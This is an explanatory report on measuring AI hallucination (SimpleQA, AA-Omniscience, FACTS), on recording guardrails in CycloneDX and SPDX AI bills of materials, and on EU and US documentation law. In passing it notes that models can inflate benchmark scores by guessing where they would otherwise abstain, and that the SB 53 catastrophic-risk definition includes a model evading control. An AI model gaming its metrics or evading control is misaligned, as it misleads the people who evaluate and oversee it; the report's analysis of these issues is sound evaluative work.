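The main score on SimpleQA Verified is F1, the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over the questions the model attempted. If a model attempts *A* of *N* questions and gets *C* right, the two accuracies are *C*/*N* and *C*/*A*, and F1 is 2*C*/(*N* + *A*). A wrong answer therefore lowers F1 more than an abstention does, but guessing often still raises it on average. One more attempt with a probability *p* of being right adds 1 to the denominator and an average of 2*p* to the numerator, which raises F1 whenever *p* is greater than half the current F1. For example, a model with an F1 of 60% would gain from any guess with more than a 30% chance of being right.

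Readers can calculate how often a model answers wrongly if they have both its F1 score and its accuracy. Haas and colleagues reported an F1 of 55.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google DeepMind later reported an accuracy of 54.5%. If both figures describe the same run, the F1 formula implies that the model attempted about 96% of the questions and got about 42% of all questions wrong. The Gemini 3 Pro announcement gives only accuracy, so readers can't do the same calculation for that model.

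AA-Omniscience penalises guessing more heavily. It subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a guess improves the expected net score only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), where they argue that most benchmarks reward guessing and so reinforce overconfidence in the later stages of training.

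Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. When it appeared in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that the leading models scored only slightly above zero. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67, even though the October revision had removed questions that had become too easy. Most models scored lower after that revision, so comparing an old card's figure with the new leaderboard could make an unchanged model seem to have got worse.

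Developers can download the public questions, so models could learn the answers. Artificial Analysis checked for this by comparing 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the models scored on average 0.2 points lower on the public set. This is good evidence against widespread memorisation, although an average could hide a single model that had memorised answers.

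*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) describes Google's FACTS suite, which has four parts. Parametric tests closed-book knowledge, Search gives the model a search tool, Multimodal contains questions about images, and Grounding requires an answer based on a supplied document. The overall score is the average of the four. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 68.8% overall. It scored 83.8% on Search and 46.1% on Multimodal. A company that wanted an assistant to read photographs of damaged cars would learn more from the Multimodal score than from the average.

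The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* explains that the benchmark's Parametric part has two accuracy measures. One counts abstentions as failures, and the other, attempted accuracy, excludes them. The suite also records a model's hedging rate, which is how often it declines to answer. In Grounding, a judge first rejects answers that don't address the request, so a model can't score well with short, evasive answers that contain nothing false.

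Google DeepMind said Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on Search and 35% lower on Parametric. If abstentions count as errors, a model can lower its error rate by guessing where it used to abstain. CCStartup reported that Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer significantly less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so part of the improvement may have come from guessing.

### Two models and 1,000 questions

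Suppose two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 600 right and 300 wrong, and abstains on 100. Model B gets 480 right and 120 wrong, and abstains on 400.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right answers as a share of all questions) | 60% | 48% | A |
| F1 | 63% | 60% | A |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 30% | 12% | B |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 33% | 20% | B |
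| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 75% | 23% | B |
| Net score (right minus wrong, per 100 questions) | 30 | 36 | B |

Both developers could truthfully advertise their models, A as more accurate and B as hallucinating less than half as often. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses *c* points, A scores 600 − 300*c* and B scores 480 − 120*c*. The scores are equal when *c* is two-thirds, and B scores higher when *c* is larger. A is probably better for someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz and will check them anyway. B is much better for the insurer's assistant, because a wrong deadline can make a customer lose a claim.

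The second-last row shows what Artificial Analysis calls the "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't answer correctly. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one. But it can rise even when the number of wrong answers stays the same. If model A learned the answers to 50 of the questions it used to abstain on, it would have 650 right answers, 300 wrong answers and 50 abstentions. Its hallucination rate would rise from 75% to 86%, although it had become more useful and made no new mistakes.

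A model can also score well on this measure while answering almost no questions correctly. A model with 20 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 970 abstentions would have a hallucination rate of 1%. In the September results, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate, 1%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score at the time.

The December leaders differ in the same way. Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 67, which implies that it got about 12% wrong and failed to give a full answer to the other 9%. Its hallucination rate must be roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest rate, 4%, but Fable had the higher net score. About one in eight of Fable's answers on this difficult test were false, though anyone who saw only the 57% might think that more than half were.

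The most useful figure for someone reading an answer is usually the share of attempted answers that are wrong, because it gives the chance that the answer is false. A company estimating how many complaints it will receive needs the share of all questions that are answered wrongly. Developers could meet both needs by publishing the number of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which would let readers calculate every measure in the table.

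### The o3 card and its successors

OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April 2025, drew attention because the newer models hallucinated more than their predecessor, o1. On PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions about people, o3 had an accuracy of 59% and a hallucination rate of 33%, compared with 47% and 16% for o1. The smaller o4-mini did worst, with 36% and 48%.

OpenAI wrote that o3 tended to make more claims overall, which led to more accurate claims and more inaccurate ones. It added that it needed more research to understand the cause. The figures support the statement that o3 made more claims. Each model's two percentages add up to less than 100, and the remainder is presumably abstentions. If so, o1 abstained on 37% of the questions and o3 on only 8%.

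The two models then resemble A and B in the example. o3 had higher accuracy and a higher F1 (61% against 58%). o1 had a higher net score (31 against 26), and a smaller share of its attempts were wrong (25% against 36%). This last difference doesn't prove that o3 was less reliable on the questions both models attempted. The questions o1 skipped were probably harder than average, so a model that attempted them would make more mistakes per attempt.

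The change was smaller on SimpleQA. o3 had an accuracy of 49% and a hallucination rate of 51%, compared with 47% and 44% for o1. Unlike o1, o3 almost never abstained, even though it was wrong about half the time. A benchmark that gave no credit for abstention would have recorded only the two-point gain in accuracy.

Four months later, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 card that, on prompts resembling ChatGPT traffic and with browsing available, GPT-5 Thinking had a 65% lower rate of false claims than o3 and 78% fewer answers with a major error. The rate rose again with GPT-5.1 before falling below the GPT-5 level with GPT-5.2. The o3 results are therefore a poor guide to current models, but they and the smaller rise with GPT-5.1 show that a more capable model can hallucinate more.

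OpenAI had also changed what it measured. The 33% for o3 is a share of questions about people, while the 0.8% for GPT-5.2 is a share of claims in answers to everyday prompts. Neither card supports the fortyfold improvement suggested by dividing one figure by the other.

### Long answers and supplied documents

A short factual question has one answer to check, but a long answer may contain dozens of claims. If each claim had an independent 0.8% chance of being wrong, an answer with seven claims would contain at least one error about 5.5% of the time. That is close to the 5.8% OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's figure counts only major errors. An answer with 50 claims would contain at least one error 33% of the time, and one with 100 claims 55% of the time. In practice, errors tend to cluster, because a model that gets a date wrong may base further claims on it. At the same error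 rate per claim, clustering would mean that more answers had no errors and some had several.

The rate per claim is usually far lower than the rate on short-question tests because much of an ordinary answer is common knowledge, while test designers choose questions that many models get wrong. A model that misses 30% of those questions may still be right about nearly everything in a letter or a summary. A model may also get isolated facts right but combine them incorrectly, which a short-answer test can't detect.

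Long answers are also harder to judge, because the judge has to split an answer into claims, decide which ones matter and find evidence for each. When OpenAI introduced the method for GPT-5, it compared its grading model with people and found that the two agreed 75% of the time on whether a claim was factual. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and concluded that the model tended to find more real errors than the people did.

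When hallucinations are rare, even a small error rate in the judge can greatly distort the measured rate. If 0.4% of a model's claims are false, and the judge catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 0.5% of the true claims, the measured rate would be 0.32% plus about 0.50%, or roughly 0.8%, twice the true rate. More than half of the reported hallucinations would be true claims. A developer comparing two models with the same judge would still usually see which one was better, but the ratio between their scores would understate the difference.

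Some failures in long answers involve no false statement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research problems. Anthropic criticised the model for "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance" and for overestimating how new its ideas were. A checker that only confirmed that each cited paper exists would pass such an answer.

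Answering from supplied documents requires a different ability, faithfulness to the source. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% on Parametric and 69.0%, with a margin of 2.1 points, on Grounding. The tasks differ in length and difficulty, so the lower Grounding score doesn't show that documents make the model less accurate. It does show that a model can have the source and still give an unfaithful answer. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* argues that developers need to improve both factual accuracy and faithfulness.

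The insurer's assistant mostly needs to be faithful to the documents it is given. A high closed-book score could mislead the insurer, because a model that has learned how most theft policies work may answer from that knowledge when the customer's policy is unusual. The insurer would learn more from a test in which the supplied document contradicts common knowledge and the correct answer follows the document.

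Some newer tests are closer to this kind of work. The legal benchmark Harvey LAB-AA has 120 private tasks in 24 practice areas, and a panel of three judges grades each piece of work. Its current version, from Artificial Analysis and the legal software company Harvey, also compares the work with the source documents. A memo that meets every other requirement but contains one material hallucination receives no credit. This is stricter than a per-claim rate, under which a 50-claim memo with one invented precedent would count as 98% accurate.

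## Where can an AI bill of materials record safeguards and hallucination methods?

An AI bill of materials is meant to be read by software, so each fact has to be in a field with a fixed name, unlike the results in developers' cards, which come with charts, footnotes and explanations that a person has to interpret. The two main file formats for AI bills of materials are CycloneDX and SPDX. In May 2026, the G7 countries also published a list of what any AI bill of materials should contain.

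Neither file format has a dedicated field for guardrails or hallucination mitigations. Authors can list a filter as a piece of software and describe some of the other measures in fields for limitations, test results and ethical risks. Some security vendors promise more. Palo Alto Networks, for example, says that AI bills of materials include hallucination mitigation strategies. Both formats accept free text, so a bill can include these strategies, but a file without them is still valid.

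### CycloneDX 1.7

CycloneDX comes from the OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit. A CycloneDX bill is usually a JSON file, which is text arranged as named values, and its main part is a list of components. CycloneDX offers thirteen component types, including types for applications, libraries, data, machine-learning models, and cryptographic keys and certificates. It has no type for guardrails, so an author would enter a simple output filter as an application or library, and a classifier as a machine-learning model.

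The choice of type matters because CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, allows only machine-learning models to have a `modelCard`, the block that holds test results and limitations. There is therefore no place to record the failure rate of an ordinary program that filters answers, or of the finished product, whose type is application.

Four fields in the block are relevant to safeguards and hallucination. The first, `technicalLimitations`, is a list of free-text statements. CycloneDX lists hallucination first among its examples of limitations, but uses the word as a synonym for sycophancy, which usually means telling users what they want to hear. Its sample list for Qwen-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, includes repetitive loops and long documents but not hallucination.

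`performanceTradeoffs` is also free text. It records what a developer gave up to gain something else, such as accuracy for speed. The insurer's citation checker would fit here, since it removes unsupported statements but also withholds some sound answers.

The `ethicalConsiderations` field is where the author names a risk and pairs it with a `mitigationStrategy`. Most of the safeguards in the Qwen-7B example appear there. The strategy against jailbreaks is to install a classifier called Qwen3Guard to filter inputs and outputs. The strategy against hallucination is to add an instruction to the prompt and to use retrieval so that the model answers from verified documents.

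However, CycloneDX defines a mitigation strategy as a recommended step for people using the model. The Qwen-7B entry recommends that a deployer install a filter but doesn't record that anyone has installed one. In CycloneDX's example for a text-to-speech model, the strategy against voice impersonation is also an instruction, to limit access and add watermarks. A deployer that already had these measures in place could write an almost identical sentence, so software reading the field can't distinguish a working safeguard from a suggestion.

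The fourth field, `performanceMetrics`, is the natural place for a hallucination rate. Each metric has a type and a value, with an optional slice (the part of the data it covers) and confidence interval. In the text-to-speech example, the word error rate is 3.2% for general English, with an interval from 3.0% to 3.5%. There are no fields for the number of questions, the judge or whether the safeguards were on, so the author has to put these in the metric's name.

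Validation software checks that the fields are in the right form, but not that the numbers make sense. The guide's example for Qwen-7B has fields in the right form, but it gives a score of 58.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with a confidence interval from 94.28 to 95.72. The interval seems to be centred on the confidence level, 95%, instead of on the score. With the guide's margin of 0.72, it should run from 57.48 to 58.92.

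The guide lists "safety guardrails" among the things a bill typically documents, along with intended uses and known limitations, but none of the fields it describes is for guardrails. Authors can add custom properties, which are pairs of names and values, and CycloneDX reserves some names so that everyone uses the same ones. Its *cdx:ai-ml Namespace Taxonomy* reserves names for properties of models, prompts and tokenizers (the programs that split text into units for a model). The property closest to a safeguard is `tune_method`, which can record that a developer trained a model with human feedback, but not whether the aim was to make the model refuse dangerous requests, abstain more often or sound friendlier.

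Reserved names help only if people use them consistently. The CycloneDX taxonomy defines `tune_method` but uses `tuning_method in the example`. The guide calls a property `languages` where the taxonomy has `language`. Software that searches for one spelling would miss the other, and names that companies invent for their own guardrails would probably vary much more.

CycloneDX has specific places to record some of the six layers of safeguards, but not all of them. Authors can describe data filtering in a dataset's entry, which covers selection and preprocessing. They can list filters as components. They can do the same with system instructions, since CycloneDX recommends it for prompt templates. Access limits and monitoring by staff are not software, so authors have to describe them in free text.

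Even when the format lists a filter, it can't show whether the filter is switched on. CycloneDX requires authors to set a component's `scope` to "required" if it is installed, even when the configuration prevents anything from calling it. A disabled filter therefore gets the same label as an active one. The rule makes sense for a security team looking for flawed code, because someone might later switch the component on.

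### SPDX 3.0.1

SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, began as a way to list the licences of open-source software. It groups its fields into profiles, each covering one subject. The conformance rules of its AI profile still reflect this origin. They require the record for every AI package to include both the licence its developer declares and the licence the record's author concludes is correct. A file can meet these rules without mentioning any limitations or safeguards.

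SPDX's *limitation* field holds free text, with a warning that it may not be exhaustive. SPDX's example is poor accuracy for one demographic group. A limitation can apply to the whole AI package or to a model inside it, which makes SPDX more flexible than CycloneDX here. The insurer could describe its entire assistant as an AI package and list the errors that the citation checker misses. But the field doesn't distinguish model limitations from system limitations, so whoever fills it in has to state which kind each one is.

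The `metric` field pairs the name of a measurement with its value, so it can record a hallucination rate. The confidence interval and test details have to go into the same pair or into another document.

The SPDX field *informationAboutApplication* is the best place to describe a filter. It holds a free-text account of how a program uses the model, and SPDX suggests including other AI models, outside services and any preprocessing of the input. An input filter is preprocessing, and the citation checker is another AI model. SPDX doesn't mention checks on the output, but authors may add any other relevant detail.

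SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment*, the only field with "safety" in its name, records a level of risk as serious, high, medium or low. The level comes from a method that European authorities use for consumer products. An assessor imagines how a product could injure someone, then combines estimates of the injury's severity and likelihood. This method suits household appliances better than a chatbot that gives a customer the wrong deadline, because the customer loses money but isn't injured.

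The field has no space for measures taken to reduce the risk. If the insurer rated its assistant "medium" without the checker and "low" with it, the record would contain only "low". A reader couldn't tell whether the assistant was low-risk on its own or only with a checker that might fail. According to SPDX, the categories also differ from those of the EU's AI Act, so "high" in this field doesn't mean "high-risk" in the legal sense.

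### The G7 minimum elements

The G7 guidance names guardrails more directly than either file format does. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) describes the guidance as joint and voluntary, issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partners in the other G7 countries and the European Union. The guidance, published on 12 May 2026, lists the information to record in seven clusters and leaves the choice of file format to whoever writes the bill of materials.

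The guidance has an element for security controls, and its examples include input and output filters and protections against prompt injection. The model description has an element for known limitations. The guidance has no element for factual reliability.

The insurer could therefore list its output filter as a security control. The citation checker is harder to classify. It also filters output, but it protects customers from the model's own mistakes, which can happen without an attack. Under a reasonable reading of the guidance, a company could either list the checker as a security control or leave it out. The hallucination itself could go under known limitations, but that entry would record only that the problem exists.

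### Why hallucination has no place of its own

All three specifications extend the software bill of materials to AI. SPDX began with licences but now also has a security profile. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025), which made version 1.7 an official standard, describes CycloneDX as a format for information relevant to supply-chain transparency and cybersecurity. A security team can use a bill of materials to find and replace a flawed component, but replacing a file does not remove hallucination.

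CycloneDX drew heavily on the TensorFlow Model Card Toolkit for its model card fields, according to its guide, because few other frameworks were available at the time. Google had built the toolkit around Mitchell and colleagues' model card, whose one prompt about safeguards came under ethical considerations. That is probably why a 2026 CycloneDX bill of materials still records mitigations under that heading. CycloneDX acknowledges that the field has moved on and plans significant improvements in later versions.

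Recording a hallucination rate would also take far more work than listing components. A component's version and supplier are the same in every product that contains it, so a deployer can copy them from the developer's bill of materials. But a hallucination rate changes with the questions, the documents and the software around the model, so each deployer would need to measure its own.

### A record for the insurer's assistant

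The following CycloneDX record describes the hypothetical insurer's assistant. It reuses the invented results from the citation checker's full entry, in which 46 of 400 answers contained an unsupported statement with the checker off and 11 of 400 did with it on.

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "application",
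      "bom-ref": "assistant",
      "name": "policy-assistant",
      "version": "1.4",
      "externalReferences": [
        {
          "type": "documentation",
          "url": "assistant-1.4-system-card.pdf"
        }
      ],
      "properties": [
        {
          "name": "insurer:unsupported-answers:checker-on",
          "value": "11 of 400 (2.8%; 95% interval 1.5% to 4.9%)"
        }
      ]
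    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "answer-model",
      "name": "policy-answer-model",
      "version": "1.4",
      "modelCard": {
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [
            {
              "type": "Unsupported answers, retrieval on, checker off",
              "value": "11.5%",
              "slice": "Customer questions in English",
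              "confidenceInterval": {
                "lowerBound": "8.7%",
                "upperBound": "15.0%"
              }
            }
          ]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "ethicalConsiderations": [
            {
              "name": "Hallucination about cover, limits or deadlines",
              "mitigationStrategy": "In use: retrieval; citation-checker 2.1"
            }
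          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "bom-ref": "checker",
      "name": "citation-checker",
      "version": "2.1",
      "description": "Checks each draft before the customer sees it",
      "modelCard": {
        "quantitativeAnalysis": {
          "performanceMetrics": [
            {
              "type": "Share of unsupported answers caught",
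              "value": "76%",
              "slice": "Customer questions in English",
              "confidenceInterval": {
                "lowerBound": "62%",
                "upperBound": "86%"
              }
            }
          ]
        },
        "considerations": {
          "technicalLimitations": [
            "Cannot detect errors in the policy documents",
            "Misses exceptions that depend on two clauses",
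            "Untested in languages other than English"
          ],
          "performanceTradeoffs": [
            "Withheld 14 of 354 sound answers"
          ]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "application",
      "bom-ref": "filter",
      "name": "output-filter",
      "version": "3.0",
      "description": "Blocks other customers' details and promises to pay",
      "properties": [
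        { "name": "insurer:role", "value": "guardrail" }
      ]
    },
    {
      "type": "data",
      "bom-ref": "policies",
      "name": "policy-documents",
      "version": "2026-11-02"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    {
      "ref": "assistant",
      "dependsOn": ["answer-model", "checker", "filter", "policies"]
    }
  ]
}
```

An AI bill of materials works well for recording names and versions. If someone found a way around version 3.0 of the output filter, a company with dozens of assistants could search its bills to find every assistant that used that version. The checker is a model, so it can have its own model card. It caught 35 of 46 unsupported answers (76%), assuming that the assistant wrote the same drafts in both runs.

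The assistant's rate with the checker on, 2.8%, is the most useful figure because customers use the whole assistant. It also fits the bill of materials worst, because the assistant is an application and can't have a model card. The insurer has to put the figure in a property with a name it invents, which other companies' software won't recognise.

Moving the 2.8% rate to the answer model's card would put it in a standard field but would attribute the checker's effect to the model. A deployer that used the model without the checker might then expect an unsupported statement in about one answer in 36, when the rate in the test was about one in nine. The record therefore gives the model's rate without the checker, 11.5%, and includes "checker off" in the name of the metric, though this figure still depends on the retrieval step.

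The standard fields also don't record the denominator. The insurer divided by all 400 questions, including the 49 for which the checker withheld the answer. Of the 351 answers customers would have seen, 3.1% had an unsupported statement. Both figures are correct, and only the property's free text shows which one is recorded.

The dependency list shows that the assistant needs the checker and the filter, but not the order in which they run or whether every answer passes through them. The insurer wrote "In use" before its mitigation strategy to show that the measures exist. A person will understand that, but software has no rule for reading it.

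| Part of a full entry | In the insurer's CycloneDX record | Nearest place in SPDX 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Component entries for the checker and filter | Package entries |
| Where it acts | Free text in the description | Free text in `informationAboutApplication` |
| Version | `version` of each component | Version of each package |
| What it should stop | Free text in the name of the risk or the filter's description | Free text in `informationAboutApplication` |
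| Test | Partly in the metric's name and slice; the rest in the linked system card | Partly in the metric's name; the rest in a linked document |
| Result | `performanceMetrics` for the two models; an invented property for the assistant | `metric` |
| What still gets through | `technicalLimitations`, for models only | `limitation`, for a model or the whole package |
| Whether it is switched on | Free text | Free text |

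The insurer could describe the test step by step in another part of the CycloneDX file, which records training and testing workflows with their tasks, inputs and outputs. A paragraph in the system card can explain the test with much less structure.

### What the next versions would add

CycloneDX announced version 2.0 for autumn 2026, with approval by Ecma International expected in December. On 19 November, the online reference still listed version 1.7 as current. The new version will have a control inventory, a document that lists protective measures independently of the threats they address. Authors will be able to give a risk three ratings: its level without controls, its level with them, and the level the company wants to reach. The insurer could then record that its assistant depends on the checker, which a single rating would not show.

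Two other additions help distinguish safeguards that someone recommends from safeguards that work. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, a bill will be able to record both declared behaviour (what the agent may do and when a person must approve) and observed behaviour. Every finding will also include its method, evidence, confidence level and the name of whoever made it. The insurer's 2.8% could appear next to an outside auditor's figure for the same assistant. The announcement contains nothing specific to hallucination, but a control inventory could include a citation checker if its author considers wrong answers a risk to control.

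SPDX is also expanding, but more slowly. SPDX (2026) released a first candidate for version 3.1 on 26 January, for testing only, and warned that features might change. Its *News & Announcements* page had listed no final version by 12 October. In the candidate, `limitation` is still free text.

The SPDX 3.1 candidate adds a safety profile for the kind of safety that engineers certify in cars, aircraft and medical devices. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) describes the profile as a way to document the evidence that such a system meets its industry's safety standards. A company that puts a language model in a medical device may find it useful, but it isn't designed for refusals or false statements.

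A profile for threats and controls would be a better fit. Bennet, who co-chairs the SPDX group for AI and datasets, lists it among the plans for the second candidate, together with links to MITRE's catalogues of attackers' techniques (ATT&CK) and defences against them (D3FEND). A filter for prompt injection would fit this scheme because prompt injection is an attacker's technique. When a model invents a deadline, there is no attacker, so the citation checker would again have no obvious entry to match.

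### New fields or a link to the card

Designers of these formats could add fields for safeguards and hallucination methods, or they could leave these to model and system cards and link to the cards from the bill. CycloneDX already supports such links, and Red Hat's proposal for system cards relies on them.

The best reason for adding fields is that software can act on them. A hospital's purchasing system could reject any assistant without an output filter, or list every product whose safeguards nobody has tested for a year. With free text, it would have to recognise "guardrail", "moderation layer" and "safety classifier" as names for similar things. An empty field is also easy to see, whereas a reader may not notice that a forty-page model card omits any mention of a filter. The SPDX AI Working Group argued something related in 2023, when it introduced its planned profiles in a talk on why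 model cards and datasheets (their equivalent for datasets) were not enough.

Developers calculate hallucination rates with different denominators, so a single "hallucination rate" field would make the figures look comparable when they are not. Buyers would sort by that field, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever measure gave the lowest number. Recording the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions would remove part of this problem, but the counts would still come from different questions.

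Fixed categories can also fit badly from the start. CycloneDX has a field for one learning approach per model, and its guide lists Qwen-7B as "supervised", although the guide's glossary describes large language models as trained with self-supervised learning. Developers use several approaches in turn, so any single choice is incomplete. A field for the type of safeguard would have the same problem with a model that both checks citations and filters personal data.

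Copying information from a card into a bill creates a second version that can be wrong. The Qwen-7B example wrongly lists 36 trillion tokens of training text and a "thinking mode" for this 2023 model; both belong to the later Qwen3 family. A link to the developer's card would have avoided these mistakes. According to Bennet, SPDX has a demonstration tool that gathers metadata from several sources, including model pages and user guides, and checks for conflicts between them, such as over licences. Such a tool could make copying safer, although it can't determine which source is right.

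A linked document may change or disappear. The insurer's record links to the system card for version 1.4, and a reader in 2028 will need that edition. Adding a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, would let the reader detect a changed or replaced file but not recover a deleted one.

New fields would also take more work to fill in than most of the existing ones. In October 2026, SPDX announced Pitloom, a tool that generates bills by reading metadata from Python projects and common model file formats. A weights file contains the names and shapes of a model's parts but no information about a filter that another company later puts in front of the model. Someone would have to write those entries by hand and keep them up to date.

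The arguments favor fields most strongly for simple facts and links for test results. A sensible division would add a few fields to the bill for a safeguard's role, where it acts, whether it is on, the date of its last test and the versions tested. The rates, method and known failures would stay in the card, which has room to explain them. If the insurer then installed version 2.2 of its citation checker, software could detect that the last test covered version 2.1 and flag the need for a new one by comparing version numbers alone.

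## What must be documented by law, and who may read it?

The G7's list for AI bills of materials is voluntary, but the European Union and California already require some developers to document their models, and New York will from January 2027. These laws deal mainly with dangerous capabilities and large-scale harm. Only the EU's rules for high-risk systems mention accuracy, and they will not apply until December 2027. The EU keeps its most detailed records confidential, while California requires developers to post theirs online.

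### General-purpose models in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, and another for high-risk systems. Under the Act, a company that builds a system on someone else's model is a "downstream provider", and an organisation that uses a system is a "deployer". The insurer is both, because it built its assistant and uses it.

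The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the law as amended in July 2026, describes three records for each general-purpose model. The developer prepares a technical file, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. The developer also gives downstream providers a shorter set of information and publishes a summary of the content used for training. The public is entitled only to this summary, which doesn't have to mention safeguards or hallucination.

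The technical file must include the results of the model's evaluation, but Article 53 doesn't specify which tests. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the minimum contents, which include architecture, training data, computing power and energy use. The items closest to safeguards are data filtering and what the developer designed the model to optimise for. The list doesn't mention accuracy, hallucination or guardrails, so a developer could arguably meet the evaluation requirement by reporting only coding and mathematics tests.

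Models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, need more documentation. It covers evaluation results and metrics, the method for identifying limitations, adversarial testing, and alignment and fine-tuning. Where relevant, it also explains how the software components, which could include filters around the model, fit together.

Downstream providers must receive enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A tendency to invent citations is a limitation in the ordinary sense, but the minimum list in the European Commission's *Annex XII* has no item for limitations. It includes the licence, the acceptable use policy and the maximum input length.

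### The Code of Practice

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its transparency chapter comes with the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which has columns showing who may receive each piece of information. Developers give downstream providers their part without being asked, but authorities must request theirs and state a legal basis and purpose.

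| Information | AI Office and national authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer cleaned and filtered its data | Yes | Yes |
| Measures to detect unsuitable data sources, such as illegal content | Yes | No |
| Training process, including any alignment with human preferences | Yes | No |
| Evaluation results, hallucination rates, guardrails | No field | No field |

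Under this form, a company building on a model would learn that the developer had filtered the data, but not that the developer had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. The company needs to know about the refusals more than an authority does, because the company's fine-tuning could weaken them.

A downstream provider can ask for more information. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), as copied in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, requires developers who sign the Code to answer such requests within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The information must be necessary for understanding the model's capabilities and limitations or for complying with the Act, and developers can still protect trade secrets. A downstream provider could reasonably use this right to request the counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in a closed-book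 test.

Signatories also keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. The Code encourages them to consider publishing the documentation but doesn't require it. It also states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The form has no field for the evaluation results that Article 53 requires, so a developer that fills in only the form might still have an incomplete file.

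The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to developers of models with systemic risk and commits them to continuously assessing whether their mitigations work. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) says that signatories must submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, and gives data filtering and staged access as examples of mitigations. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* compares the Model Report to a model card. The Model Report is the most natural place in the EU's system to record a filter's recall or a jailbreak success rate.

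*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, lists the four risks that every signatory must manage: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. An appendix to the code's safety chapter lists a tendency to "hallucinate" among the model behaviours that could contribute to systemic risk. A developer therefore has reason to consider hallucination, but mainly where it could lead to harm on a very large scale, rather than where one customer gets a wrong deadline.

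### High-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems apply to the finished product and come much closer to requiring the full entry for the insurer's citation checker. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical file to include the expected accuracy for the system's intended purpose, the metrics, and why those metrics are appropriate. The file must also cover foreseeable unintended outcomes, human oversight, cybersecurity measures and changes over the system's life. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports.

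The Act doesn't mention hallucination here either, but a false answer from a question-answering system is an accuracy problem. A citation checker would belong in the descriptions of the system's architecture and risk management. "Accuracy" can mean several things, which weakens the requirement. In the earlier example of two models and 1,000 questions, the more accurate model also gave far more wrong answers. A developer that reported only accuracy would have to defend that choice in the file, and an authority could reject it.

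The European Commission's *Article 11* directs the file to national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that assess products before sale). Smaller companies may use a simplified form. Deployers receive instructions for use instead. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to state the accuracy found in testing, the metrics, and any known circumstances that could change the expected accuracy. An out-of-date document store would surely be one such circumstance for a retrieval assistant.

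The EU has postponed these duties. The law firm Cooley identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

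Even then, the insurer probably won't need a technical file. The Act's list of sensitive areas includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not answering customers' questions about their policies. The insurer could therefore have to document the accuracy of its pricing model but not of its assistant, even though the assistant might cause a customer to lose a claim.

### California and New York

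California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of frontier models, which it defines by computing power, to publish a transparency report with each new model (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The report lists the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under their safety framework. A system card or model card that contains all this counts as the report.

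The law covers safeguards through the framework, a public document in which a large developer describes how it applies mitigations and reviews whether they are adequate. It doesn't require a list of filters, a recall figure or a false-alarm rate, and it doesn't mention hallucination or accuracy. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with certain weapons, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model evading control. False medical advice that harmed hundreds of people in separate conversations would not meet this definition.

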